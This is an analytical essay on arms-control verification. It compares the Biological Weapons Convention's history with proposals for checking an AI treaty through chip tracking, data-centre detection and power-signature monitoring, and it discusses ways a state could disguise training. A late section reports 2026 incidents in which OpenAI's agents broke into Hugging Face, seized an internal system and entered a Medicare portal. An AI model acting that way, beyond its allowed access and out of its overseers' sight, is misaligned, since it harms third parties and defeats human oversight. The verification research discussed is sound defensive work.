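Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and the AI companies' pauses were also unilateral. OpenAI, for example, did not wait for Anthropic to stop training. Nixon gave up a whole class of weapons indefinitely, while the companies stopped specific work only until they had fixed specific problems. But he was giving up very little, and the companies were delaying work central to their business. So 11 days without frontier training may have been harder for OpenAI to accept than permanently giving up germ weapons was for the American government.

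Nixon could also commit the entire country. When Anthropic waits, customers can buy from OpenAI or Google, and engineers who dislike waiting can move to those companies. A president who stopped frontier training in the United States would bind all the leading American companies, so none would lose ground to another. China would still be a worry, but if Trump is right about the size of the American lead, the United States could give up some of it and stay ahead. Trump is therefore the person best placed to repeat what Nixon did, but he has refused.

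The companies' pauses are even less like the BWC, which binds its parties until they withdraw, even when compliance is inconvenient. The EU's law is the nearest equivalent because it creates lasting duties, though it bans very little frontier AI development. Neither the Accord nor the talks with China create such duties.

Nixon's unilateral decision helped produce a binding treaty, the BWC, and the companies' pauses might do the same. The BWC opened for signature 29 months after his announcement and took almost three more years to come into force. An AI treaty on the same timetable, starting from Amodei's September essay, would open in early 2029 and take effect in 2032. Amodei warned of a swarm taking over the internet some time in 2027, before the treaty would open.

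## Secret biological programmes and a treaty without inspections

Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union signed the BWC on the day it opened for signature in April 1972, but within about two years it had created an outwardly civilian organisation to develop the weapons the treaty banned.

### Biopreparat

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, is the fullest history of what followed. It distinguishes the army's older programme, which dated from the 1920s and used natural strains, from a second one that began around the time of the treaty. The second programme was meant to use the new genetics, for example to make antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The army's institutes carried on, but much of the new work went to the civilian organisation Biopreparat. Because Biopreparat also made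 vaccines and drugs, it could recruit civilian scientists and buy equipment without attracting much notice.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, later said that it had employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites. By his account, the factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of dried anthrax in 220 days. The American programme that Nixon closed was tiny by comparison. Alibek had defected and may have exaggerated, since a larger programme would have made him seem more important. But Americans who later helped dismantle Stepnogorsk found ten 20,000-litre fermenters, far more capacity than a vaccine programme would need.

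Most of this capacity was idle in peacetime because the Soviet plan was to start mass production if war seemed likely. There was therefore no huge stockpile for a spy to find. Stepnogorsk also stood beside a factory that made products for farmers.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. American officials suspected that spores had leaked from a military laboratory in the city, and in 1980 they asked the Soviet government for an explanation. The Soviet government maintained its account, and in 1988 it sent doctors to the United States to present evidence for it. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson thought the meat explanation was plausible. People do catch anthrax from infected meat, and there had been cases among local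 livestock.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk to investigate. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), published in *Science*, reported the results. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers visited graves and interviewed survivors and the families of the dead. They identified 77 patients and mapped where each had been during the daytime in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Animals had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along the strip on 2 April, shortly before people fell ill.

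Contaminated meat would not have caused a pattern of cases that followed the wind. Two local pathologists had also hidden tissue from their autopsies, and it showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. Meselson's team concluded that the laboratory had released an aerosol, and estimated its weight at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. According to Alibek, a worker removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it.

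This was about as visible as a secret violation can be, since dozens of people died in a large city. Convincing public proof still took 15 years, and the researchers could get it only because the government that had hidden the evidence no longer existed.

### Two defectors and an admission

People who had worked in the programme exposed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the organisation to British intelligence. Britain and the United States then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied everything. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, confirmed Pasechnik's account and added to it.

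Russia's first president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty and ordered it to stop. He also told a newspaper that military work had caused the outbreak at Sverdlovsk. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, before outsiders had seen the main Russian army laboratories. Leitenberg and Zilinskas stress that those laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders, so nobody outside Russia can say how much of the programme ended.

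Defectors are also an unreliable substitute for inspectors. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories. The main source, an Iraqi exile in Germany code-named Curveball, had made them up.

### Why Moscow cheated

Soviet leaders may have thought the weapons were valuable, doubted that the United States had given up its own, or expected to get away with cheating.

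The size of the Soviet programme suggests that the leadership thought the weapons were worth having. Leitenberg and Zilinskas trace the programme partly to scientists, above all the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who persuaded the leadership that molecular biology would yield new kinds of weapon. He also wanted money for a science that had suffered badly when the state suppressed genetics under Stalin. So the leaders' belief in the weapons may have come partly from scientists who stood to benefit from it.

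There is also good evidence that Soviet scientists did not believe the United States had given up biological weapons. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites on an exchange visit and found that the production lines were long gone. Leitenberg and Zilinskas also examine evidence that American double agents had passed the Soviet Union false information about secret weapons work, which may have included biological weapons. If it did, the United States helped to convince the Soviet Union that the American renunciation was a lie. But fear of a hidden American programme would mainly have justified vaccines and detectors, because the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons for retaliation.

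The low risk of detection explains how Moscow could cheat more than why it wanted to, because that alone would not be a reason to employ 30,000 people. Belief in the weapons' value most likely drove the programme, with suspicion of the Americans as a justification. This conclusion could change if Russia opened the relevant archives.

According to the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, Washington wrongly assumed that Moscow had little incentive to cheat because the United States had itself found biological weapons to be of little military use. They think the United States might never have accepted the treaty if it had judged Soviet intentions better. Nixon's officials had carefully assessed how useful the weapons were to the United States, but the need for inspections depended on their value to the Soviet Union.

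### The search for a verification system

The negotiators deliberately left inspections out of the BWC. As Vaynman and Volpe recount, the Soviet Union would have found visits to its sites too intrusive to accept, and the United States chose to rely on its own intelligence.

After Yeltsin's admission, the parties tried to add a way to check compliance with the treaty. A group of government experts assessed 21 possible measures, and in January 1995 negotiations began on a protocol. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 200 pages. States would have declared the laboratories and factories most relevant to the treaty, and a new organisation would have visited some of them, chosen at random. A state that suspected another of cheating could have asked for an investigation.

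On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that redrafting could not fix it. He argued that it would not catch determined cheats and would put defence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. These objections can both be right, because an inspector who spends two days in a vaccine plant might learn how the company grows its cells without learning whether it made something else the month before. Giving the inspector more access would make cheating easier to detect but would also expose more confidential information.

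The American government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from equipment anyone could buy, and planned to produce a strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines. Officials said the work was defensive, which the treaty permits. But Article I also bans equipment and means of delivery designed for hostile use, so an inspector who found the bomblet could reasonably have questioned its purpose.

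Most of the other negotiators would have continued, but did not want a system that excluded the country with the largest biotechnology industry. For two decades the parties met regularly to discuss the treaty but negotiated no additions to it.

In 2022 the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it. The group's mandate covers "specific and effective measures, including possible legally binding measures", as quoted in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024). The group has struggled to finish its work. *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) records that the seventh session, in December 2025, ended without a final report and that the chairman scheduled another session for February. The ninth session closed on 21 August 2026 with a brief procedural report, and by the following week the group's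 draft recommendations were in their seventh revision (CBW Events, 2026).

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress in August on a mechanism for reviewing new science and technology. Delegates remained far apart on transfers. Some wanted easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes, and others wanted to keep their right to refuse sales that might help someone make a weapon. The same dispute arose in 1925, when countries without a chemical industry objected to an export ban.

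At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, Donald Trump said the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a notable change for the country that had ended the talks in 2001, but he did not explain how the system would work. AI could probably help analysts compare declarations with trade records, scientific papers and satellite pictures. It would still need information from inside the buildings, and governments would have to decide whether to provide it. A system that relied only on public records would avoid Mahley's worry about secrets, but it might have missed the weapons work at Stepnogorsk.

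At the start of December 2026, the working group had five negotiating days left (7 to 11 December, according to UNODA) before the treaty's review conference in 2027. It is supposed to make recommendations in seven areas, including compliance and verification. Even if the group agrees on a report, the BWC will enter 2027 without inspectors, because states would still have to negotiate any verification system it recommended.

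### Accusations that nobody can settle

Without inspectors, governments accuse one another and outsiders have to decide whom to believe. The US State Department's 2025 compliance report assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, which would violate the treaty. It also raises concerns about activities in China and Iran. All four governments deny wrongdoing. The public version includes little of the evidence, so readers' trust in it may depend on whether they recall Curveball's false claims about Iraqi biological weapons or the real Soviet programme hidden behind Biopreparat.

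In 2022 Russia itself accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate, which is the remedy the BWC provides. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal, while three countries voted against it and ten abstained. Few governments found Russia's evidence convincing, but the vote could not show that the accusation was false. A respected inspectorate could have examined the laboratories, so the lack of one can hurt countries that follow the treaty as well as help those that violate it.

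Britain made its most recent charge in October 2026, when the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* said Russia had "highly likely" used the toxin epibatidine to poison the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024. Epibatidine occurs naturally in certain frogs, and the BWC covers toxins as well as germs. Britain made the statement to the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons. The CWC also covers natural toxic chemicals, and it has inspectors and laboratories.

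### Detection and disclosure

Mahley's two objections are the basis of a general theory of arms control that Vaynman and Volpe published in the journal *International Organization*. An agreement has to reveal enough for each side to detect cheating without disclosing other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology determine how hard this is.

The first is distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether people develop and deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no merchant ship carries, but an outsider can't tell what a flask of anthrax is for by looking at it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart.

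Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy, and it determines how much an inspector might learn by accident. It is high when a technology has many uses and each additional use costs little. An inspector who visits a drone factory may learn about engines, sensors and software that the owner also uses in many other weapons and products. A visit to a nuclear plant would reveal less about the owner's other technology. Vaynman and Volpe rate integration separately for the armed forces and the economy, because some technologies are common in one and rare in the other.

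The two features together produce four zones:

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | *Permissive zone.* Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range rockets after 1970 | *Detection constraint.* Agreement usually needs close inspection, which states can tolerate. Example: nuclear technology |
| **High integration** | *Disclosure constraint.* States limit inspections or rely on their own intelligence. Example: warships | *Dead zone.* States need close inspection but cannot accept it. Example: cyber weapons |

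The theory works well for nuclear technology. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons needed inspectors inside the plants. In 1967, West Germany worried that the Soviet Union would use inspections to steal its nuclear technology, but it had no similar fears for its armed forces. It also saw a benefit in letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without any inspections, since intelligence services could usually recognise a battleship under construction.

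A technology can also move between zones. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Both countries used similar rockets and launch pads for missiles and for space flight, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still launched from well-known sites. American analysts could tell them apart from a distance, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change in the rockets mattered independently of better satellites.

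By contrast, arms control in space became harder as the technology developed. Early satellites had narrow, recognisable purposes, and the 1967 treaty against placing nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspections. During the 1970s, spacecraft became able to approach and dock with one another, which could be used to repair or wreck satellites. Satellites also became essential to armies and businesses. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the American space shuttle to count as a weapon, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that it wasn't one. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration said that inspections might disclose information and create "an unacceptable risk".

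### Twenty-four technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on all 24 technologies that, by their definition, states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. Some technologies' ratings changed over time, so the 24 technologies make 29 episodes. Two episodes are in the permissive zone, six are under the detection constraint, sixteen are under the disclosure constraint and five are in the dead zone. They judge that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

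No episode counts against the theory, but this is only limited evidence for it. Under the detection constraint, the theory predicts modest prospects for agreement, and close inspections where states reach one. The nuclear treaty fits this well. But the paper also finds strong support in the failed missile freeze, which produced no agreement, and in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had no inspections. It gives reasons in each case. The Protocol, for example, dealt with the detection problem by banning only the use of the weapons, which other states can see. A theory that can accommodate a treaty with inspections, a treaty without them and no treaty at all is hard to refute, though it may still be useful for explaining what negotiators argued about.

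The dead zone contains cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biological technology since 1953. Motor vehicles are a weak test of the theory, because there is no sign that governments ever seriously tried to limit them. Governments at least considered an agreement on each of the other four, but only biological technology has a treaty, the BWC.

Vaynman and Volpe think even the BWC supports their expectations, because its lack of verification left it badly flawed. Their appendix suggests that having no treaty might have been better than having one with such compliance problems. This is doubtful, because the Soviet Union would presumably have made the weapons anyway, and the United States had given up its own before the treaty existed. If the treaty discouraged even a few other countries from starting a programme, it was probably worth having despite the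 false reassurance it gave.

The dates also fit the theory poorly. Vaynman and Volpe rate biology as highly integrated into the civilian economy from 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. But they write in their appendix that genetic engineering, which took off in 1973, was what mattered for the economy. Governments negotiated the BWC before that, between 1968 and 1971, when there was hardly a biotechnology industry for inspectors to spy on. By that timeline the treaty belongs under the detection constraint, where the theory would predict either inspections or a narrow agreement, but the BWC was a broad agreement without inspections.

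Washington's mistake about Soviet incentives, which the paper lists as an additional factor, better explains why the 1972 treaty had no inspections. The dead zone is a much more convincing explanation for 2001, when biotechnology was a large industry full of trade secrets and its companies opposed inspections.

### Why chemical weapons got inspectors

Chemical technology is the hardest case for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe give it the same ratings as biological technology since 1953. Both technologies have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and both are rare in the armed forces but common in the economy. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry under the detection constraint, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has one of the most intrusive inspection systems of any arms treaty.

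In the main article, Vaynman and Volpe say only that chemical weapons had a niche role in the armed forces, which is equally true of biological weapons. They give a fuller reason in the appendix: when military and civilian integration differ, the zone depends on whether military or commercial concerns played the bigger part in the debate. In the chemical case, the armed forces saw more to gain than to lose from inspections, and the industry could accept them. Regulators in many countries already inspected chemical plants because of pollution and accidents. By the 1990s the technology was also old and widespread, so most plants had few secrets that a competitor could use. Biotechnology companies, however, had new discoveries to protect and strongly opposed inspections.

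The negotiators of the chemical treaty also found ways to limit what inspectors could learn. An inspector may enter any site, but the owner can lock away documents and cover sensitive equipment. Industry helped design these rules. The Soviet Union had accepted compulsory inspections in 1987, after the West had insisted for years that there could be no treaty without them.

This is a sensible account of why the two treaties differ, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about military secrets, which should put both technologies under the detection constraint. One can learn that commercial concerns prevailed in biology only by studying the negotiations, when their outcome is already known. In his essay for the NTI collection, Volpe treats biotechnology as integrated into the armed forces too, which would put it in the dead zone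 without this extra step. The 2023 appendix acknowledges that armies were using biotechnology for energy, materials and medicine, but counts this as part of biotechnology's growing civilian use.

*Biological Discombobulation* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009) reports Gregory Koblentz's complaint that terms such as "chem-bio" have made biological weapons harder to understand. The comparison supports him, because two technologies can be equally common in the economy and still differ greatly in the value of the secrets an inspector could steal. If that value is what matters, a technology might become easier to inspect as it gets older and more heavily regulated, even if it remains just as common.

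Inspections have not made the chemical treaty foolproof either. Britain credits it with helping to rid the world of all declared stockpiles, but in November 2026 the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* accused Russia of repeated violations, including the nerve-agent attack in Britain in 2018, the two poisonings of Navalny and the use of riot-control chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine. Inspectors are good at counting shells and checking factories, but a few grams of poison in a secret laboratory are much harder to find. Such a small amount does, however, threaten far fewer people than a stockpile.

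### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall in the dead zone. Any sign that a system is for military use will probably be hidden in its code, so an inspector would need to see how the system works inside. But armies and companies will use AI for so many things that governments will fear what else the inspector might learn. They expect this to defeat attempts at international control even if countries agree on the dangers and none is far ahead.

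The chemical case partly supports this forecast. Unlike the chemical industry of the 1990s, frontier AI is young and lightly regulated, and its developers' most valuable secrets are files that somebody could copy. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI and Anthropic withhold some access even from evaluators they have invited, and they would presumably be more reluctant to admit inspectors from a rival country.

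However, the forecast goes further than the data. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that only improve other weapons or serve as parts of them, such as electricity and microprocessors. They call AI "an enabling technology for numerous other capabilities", so they would probably have had to exclude much of it too. In the appendix, they rate semiconductors and powerful computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, like everything in the dead zone. But they warn against treating the lack of treaties on such things as evidence for the theory, because governments had little to gain from limiting them. If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for everyone, governments would have much more to gain from an agreement on it than from one on microprocessors.

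The forecast also concerns separating military AI from civilian AI, which not every treaty would require. A ban on AI-controlled weapons would require it, but a ban on superintelligence would apply to hospitals and armies alike, so inspectors would have no reason to ask what a system was for. They would have to determine whether anyone was building a system above the permitted level. That may also be hard, but the overlap between civilian and military uses does not make it harder. The disclosure problem would remain, because inspectors checking what a system could do might also see a great deal else.

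Vaynman and Volpe advise managing behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology falls in the dead zone. Governments would agree on which uses of AI to ban and watch for the effects, the same approach as in the Geneva Protocol. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge the drawback that other states can respond only after the damage is done, but think it may be tolerable. It probably is for a cyberattack on a bank. But a state that feared losing control of a superintelligent system would need to know about the system before it did anything, so it would still have to find a way to look inside other countries' AI programmes.

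## Could a hidden AI programme be detected?

Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments could not check whether others were obeying limits on AI. Whether they are right depends on which part of an AI programme governments would need to inspect. A developer needs chips, a data centre to house and power them, and algorithms, the methods by which a model learns. Training uses these to produce the model's weights, the file of numbers that determines how it behaves. Someone then uses the model.

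| Part | What outsiders can see | What needs access | What access could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, exports, many sales | A count of the chips in a building | How much computing power a country has, and where |
| Data centres | Large buildings, cooling equipment, heavy electricity use | What the machines inside are | Layout and weak points, which would help a saboteur |
| Training runs | Almost nothing | Power readings, activity records, code | Training methods and data, and the timing of the next model |
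| Weights | Nothing, unless the developer publishes them | Secure tests of the model | The model itself, if someone copies the file |
| Algorithms | Published papers, hiring | Source code, interviews with researchers | Methods that would let a rival train more cheaply |
| Use | Public products, harm to outsiders | Records of requests and answers | Customers' private data, military plans |

### Counting the chips

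Most proposals for checking an AI treaty start with chips, because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could therefore track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed. Biology has no such bottleneck, and the Pentagon assembled its small germ factory from equipment anyone could buy.

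Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

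A million chips would be more than enough for a serious secret programme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) states that frontier development was approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. But the missing chips probably belong to many different buyers. Epoch worked from public sources, so an intelligence agency could presumably find more of them.

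### Finding the building

Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's size by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd on a fairly small building. A program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hotel or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

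Electricity records are of limited help in detecting a hidden AI programme. A power company can easily notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads, so someone would still have to look inside the building to find out what the power is for.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a state hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think this would be difficult at the upper end. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that even a site with 100,000 chips could work under the sea, but maintaining it would be extremely hard. An ordinary industrial building would be a much easier hiding place, since deliveries and staff would attract little attention.

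Whether a hidden site matters depends on what the treaty forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. If each H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, which is about 40% of its rated speed, a secret site would reach those limits in roughly the following times:

| Limit on training | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
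|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> operations | 8 years | 10 months |

To exceed the loosest limit, a state with 10,000 hidden chips would have to keep its programme secret for eight years, and somebody would probably reveal it. The same state could exceed the strictest limit before anyone noticed. A stricter limit leaves more room for error in judging which systems are dangerous, but it is much harder to enforce.

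### Checking a site that inspectors know about

A state could also cheat in a data centre it had declared. Baker and colleagues, in a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, divide the task of detecting cheating into four checks. Inspectors would confirm that each declared model came from the training the state described and that it had the properties the treaty required. They would also account for all the computing at known sites and look for hidden sites.

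The state would first declare what each data centre had been doing. Inspectors would rerun a sample of that work on a cluster that both sides trusted and check whether the results matched. They would then compare the computing needed for all the declared work with what the site could have done in that time. If too little was left over for a forbidden training run, the state would have shown that it complied.

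This requires precise accounts of computing use. If inspectors could not explain 5% of a year's computing at a site with 10,000 chips, the unexplained part would be about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is six times the strictest limit in the table but less than 1% of the loosest.

Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence for these checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. Security features inside each chip could record what it had done. Devices attached to the cables could read the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure how much power the chips used. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies.

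The sensors have produced the most encouraging recent results. During training, chips alternate between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. This cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that tracks the cycle in readings from a meter on the power supply, even when its timing drifts. In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes and wrongly flagged 1% of cases in which the site was running a model for users.

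They then tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked well was to vary greatly how much work the chips did in each cycle. This hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing.

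A power meter can show that a site is training AI without exposing its code, data or weights. This avoids much of the conflict between detection and secrecy that Vaynman and Volpe describe. But the power readings came from a mathematical model, not a real data centre, and other machines with a regular cycle can set off the alarm. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate used for the day-long test, inspectors monitoring 1,000 compliant sites would have about one false alarm a day to investigate, and they would need some right to enter the sites to do so.

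### How much of this is ready?

Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. They think most other methods need years of research, though a device that would sit beside a chip and check its work could be ready for testing within two years if funded. They also like the simpler idea of connecting chips in groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

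Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but determined states could probably evade the technical methods until engineers improve them substantially. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, which is encouraging, though nobody has yet built much of the equipment or tried hard to defeat it.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose going beyond detection by building limits into the chips, so that a large cluster could not exceed its permitted amount of training. The whole system, which they call a "Compute Pause Button", would also include a chip register and export controls. They accept that the hardware changes are not ready. A chip that enforces a treaty would give power to whoever controls it, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring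 several parties to approve any enforcement.

Until the devices work, inspectors would need more access to compensate. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about this largely because they assume that governments want an agreement badly enough to allow it. But the United States and the Soviet Union both preferred a biological treaty without inspections to one with them.

### Lessons from five agreements

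Wasil and colleagues studied the Biological Weapons Convention alongside the nuclear inspectorate, the treaties that reduced American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the chemical weapons inspectorate, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate their arms exports. They conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification. They expect states to accept more intrusive inspections if those states think the danger is greater, and they recommend sharing the benefits of safe AI with countries that join.

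Their cases also show the limits of inspection. Iran belonged to a treaty with inspectors, but an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002. Defectors had earlier exposed the Soviet biological programme. This is a good argument for the whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues propose, since insiders can reveal a site that inspectors do not know exists.

Inspections also last only as long as both sides allow them. After invading Ukraine, Russia stopped admitting American inspectors under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). If a state ended inspections under an AI treaty, it could use its existing data centres to start a forbidden run the same week.

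When the United States rejected inspections for the biological treaty in 2001, it objected partly because a cheat could work in a laboratory it had no duty to declare. AI has the same problem, since Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If inspectors would catch 87% of forbidden runs at known sites but had only a 40% chance of finding a hidden site, a cheat would build the hidden site. In the simple model of two rivals, with a penalty of 10, the chance of detection had to be above 50% to deter cheating on very risky AI. A 40% chance would be too low, so better power meters at known sites would not be enough on their own.

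### Cheaper, scattered and copied

Better algorithms are the most serious long-term problem for any treaty based on chips. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, the 10,000 hidden chips that would need eight years to reach the loosest limit today could, five years from now, train an equally capable system in three months. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts keep lowering the limit, using standard tests to measure how much ability developers get from a given amount of computing. This is sensible, but each reduction means inspectors must find smaller sites. Inspectors would also need to know about the latest algorithms, and a secret programme would not disclose its own.

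A state could also scatter its chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might train a model together, so inspectors may have to monitor data centres that would be harmless on their own. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Scattering does little to help a state cheat if governments already know where every chip is, but it helps a great deal if hundreds of thousands of chips went missing before the treaty began.

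Copying poses a different problem because a copied model needs no training. Klyman and Piliero warned that published models spread freely. A thief who stole an unpublished model could run it on far fewer chips than its developer had used to train it, so counting chips would not reveal the theft. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in heavily secured, closely monitored data centres, which might work for a model that has never left them. A vial of a dangerous germ presents a similar difficulty, because it is easy to hide and can grow into a large supply. Unlike a vial, though, weights can be sent to another continent over a network.

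### What OpenAI knew about its own agents

An inspector can learn from a company's records only if they are good and somebody understands them. Two incidents in 2026 suggest that a company can be slow to understand its own records.

According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced it on 16 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* records that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about it, apparently unaware that its agents were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July, and told the public on 21 July.

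There had been earlier signs. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about related activity, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July other staff shut down an internal system after finding that agents had taken it over. Cyber tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says the people in charge of incident response did not understand at the time how significant the agents' communication was.

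OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the signs in May and June. Inspectors under a treaty would need the power to choose which dates they examine.

OpenAI took much longer to notice the second incident. On 18 June, US time, one of its agents entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. This time OpenAI found out before the victim did. It emailed Services Australia, which administers Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after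 the agent first got in.

OpenAI told the Australian government that it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government was slow too. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it until 19 September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

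These delays show that a company can have records without knowing what they mean. If OpenAI needed about eight weeks to find the Medicare intrusion in its own records, foreign inspectors with less access would probably not do better. It would be easier for inspectors to decide only whether a large training run was under way, because they would not have to understand what any agent was doing. The delays don't indicate how long a secret data centre would stay hidden, since OpenAI was not trying to hide a forbidden programme.

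The incidents also show one way in which AI is easier to investigate than biology. OpenAI could reconstruct what its agents had done weeks earlier from computer records, whereas Meselson's team had to work out what happened at Sverdlovsk from graves, interviews and weather data. However, OpenAI kept those records itself, and a government that meant to cheat could delete its records or never create any. An AI treaty that relied on such records alone would have much the same weakness as the BWC, which relies on states to report on themselves.

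### Three different secrets

A state with a forbidden programme may want to hide that the programme exists, what it can produce, or what it is for.

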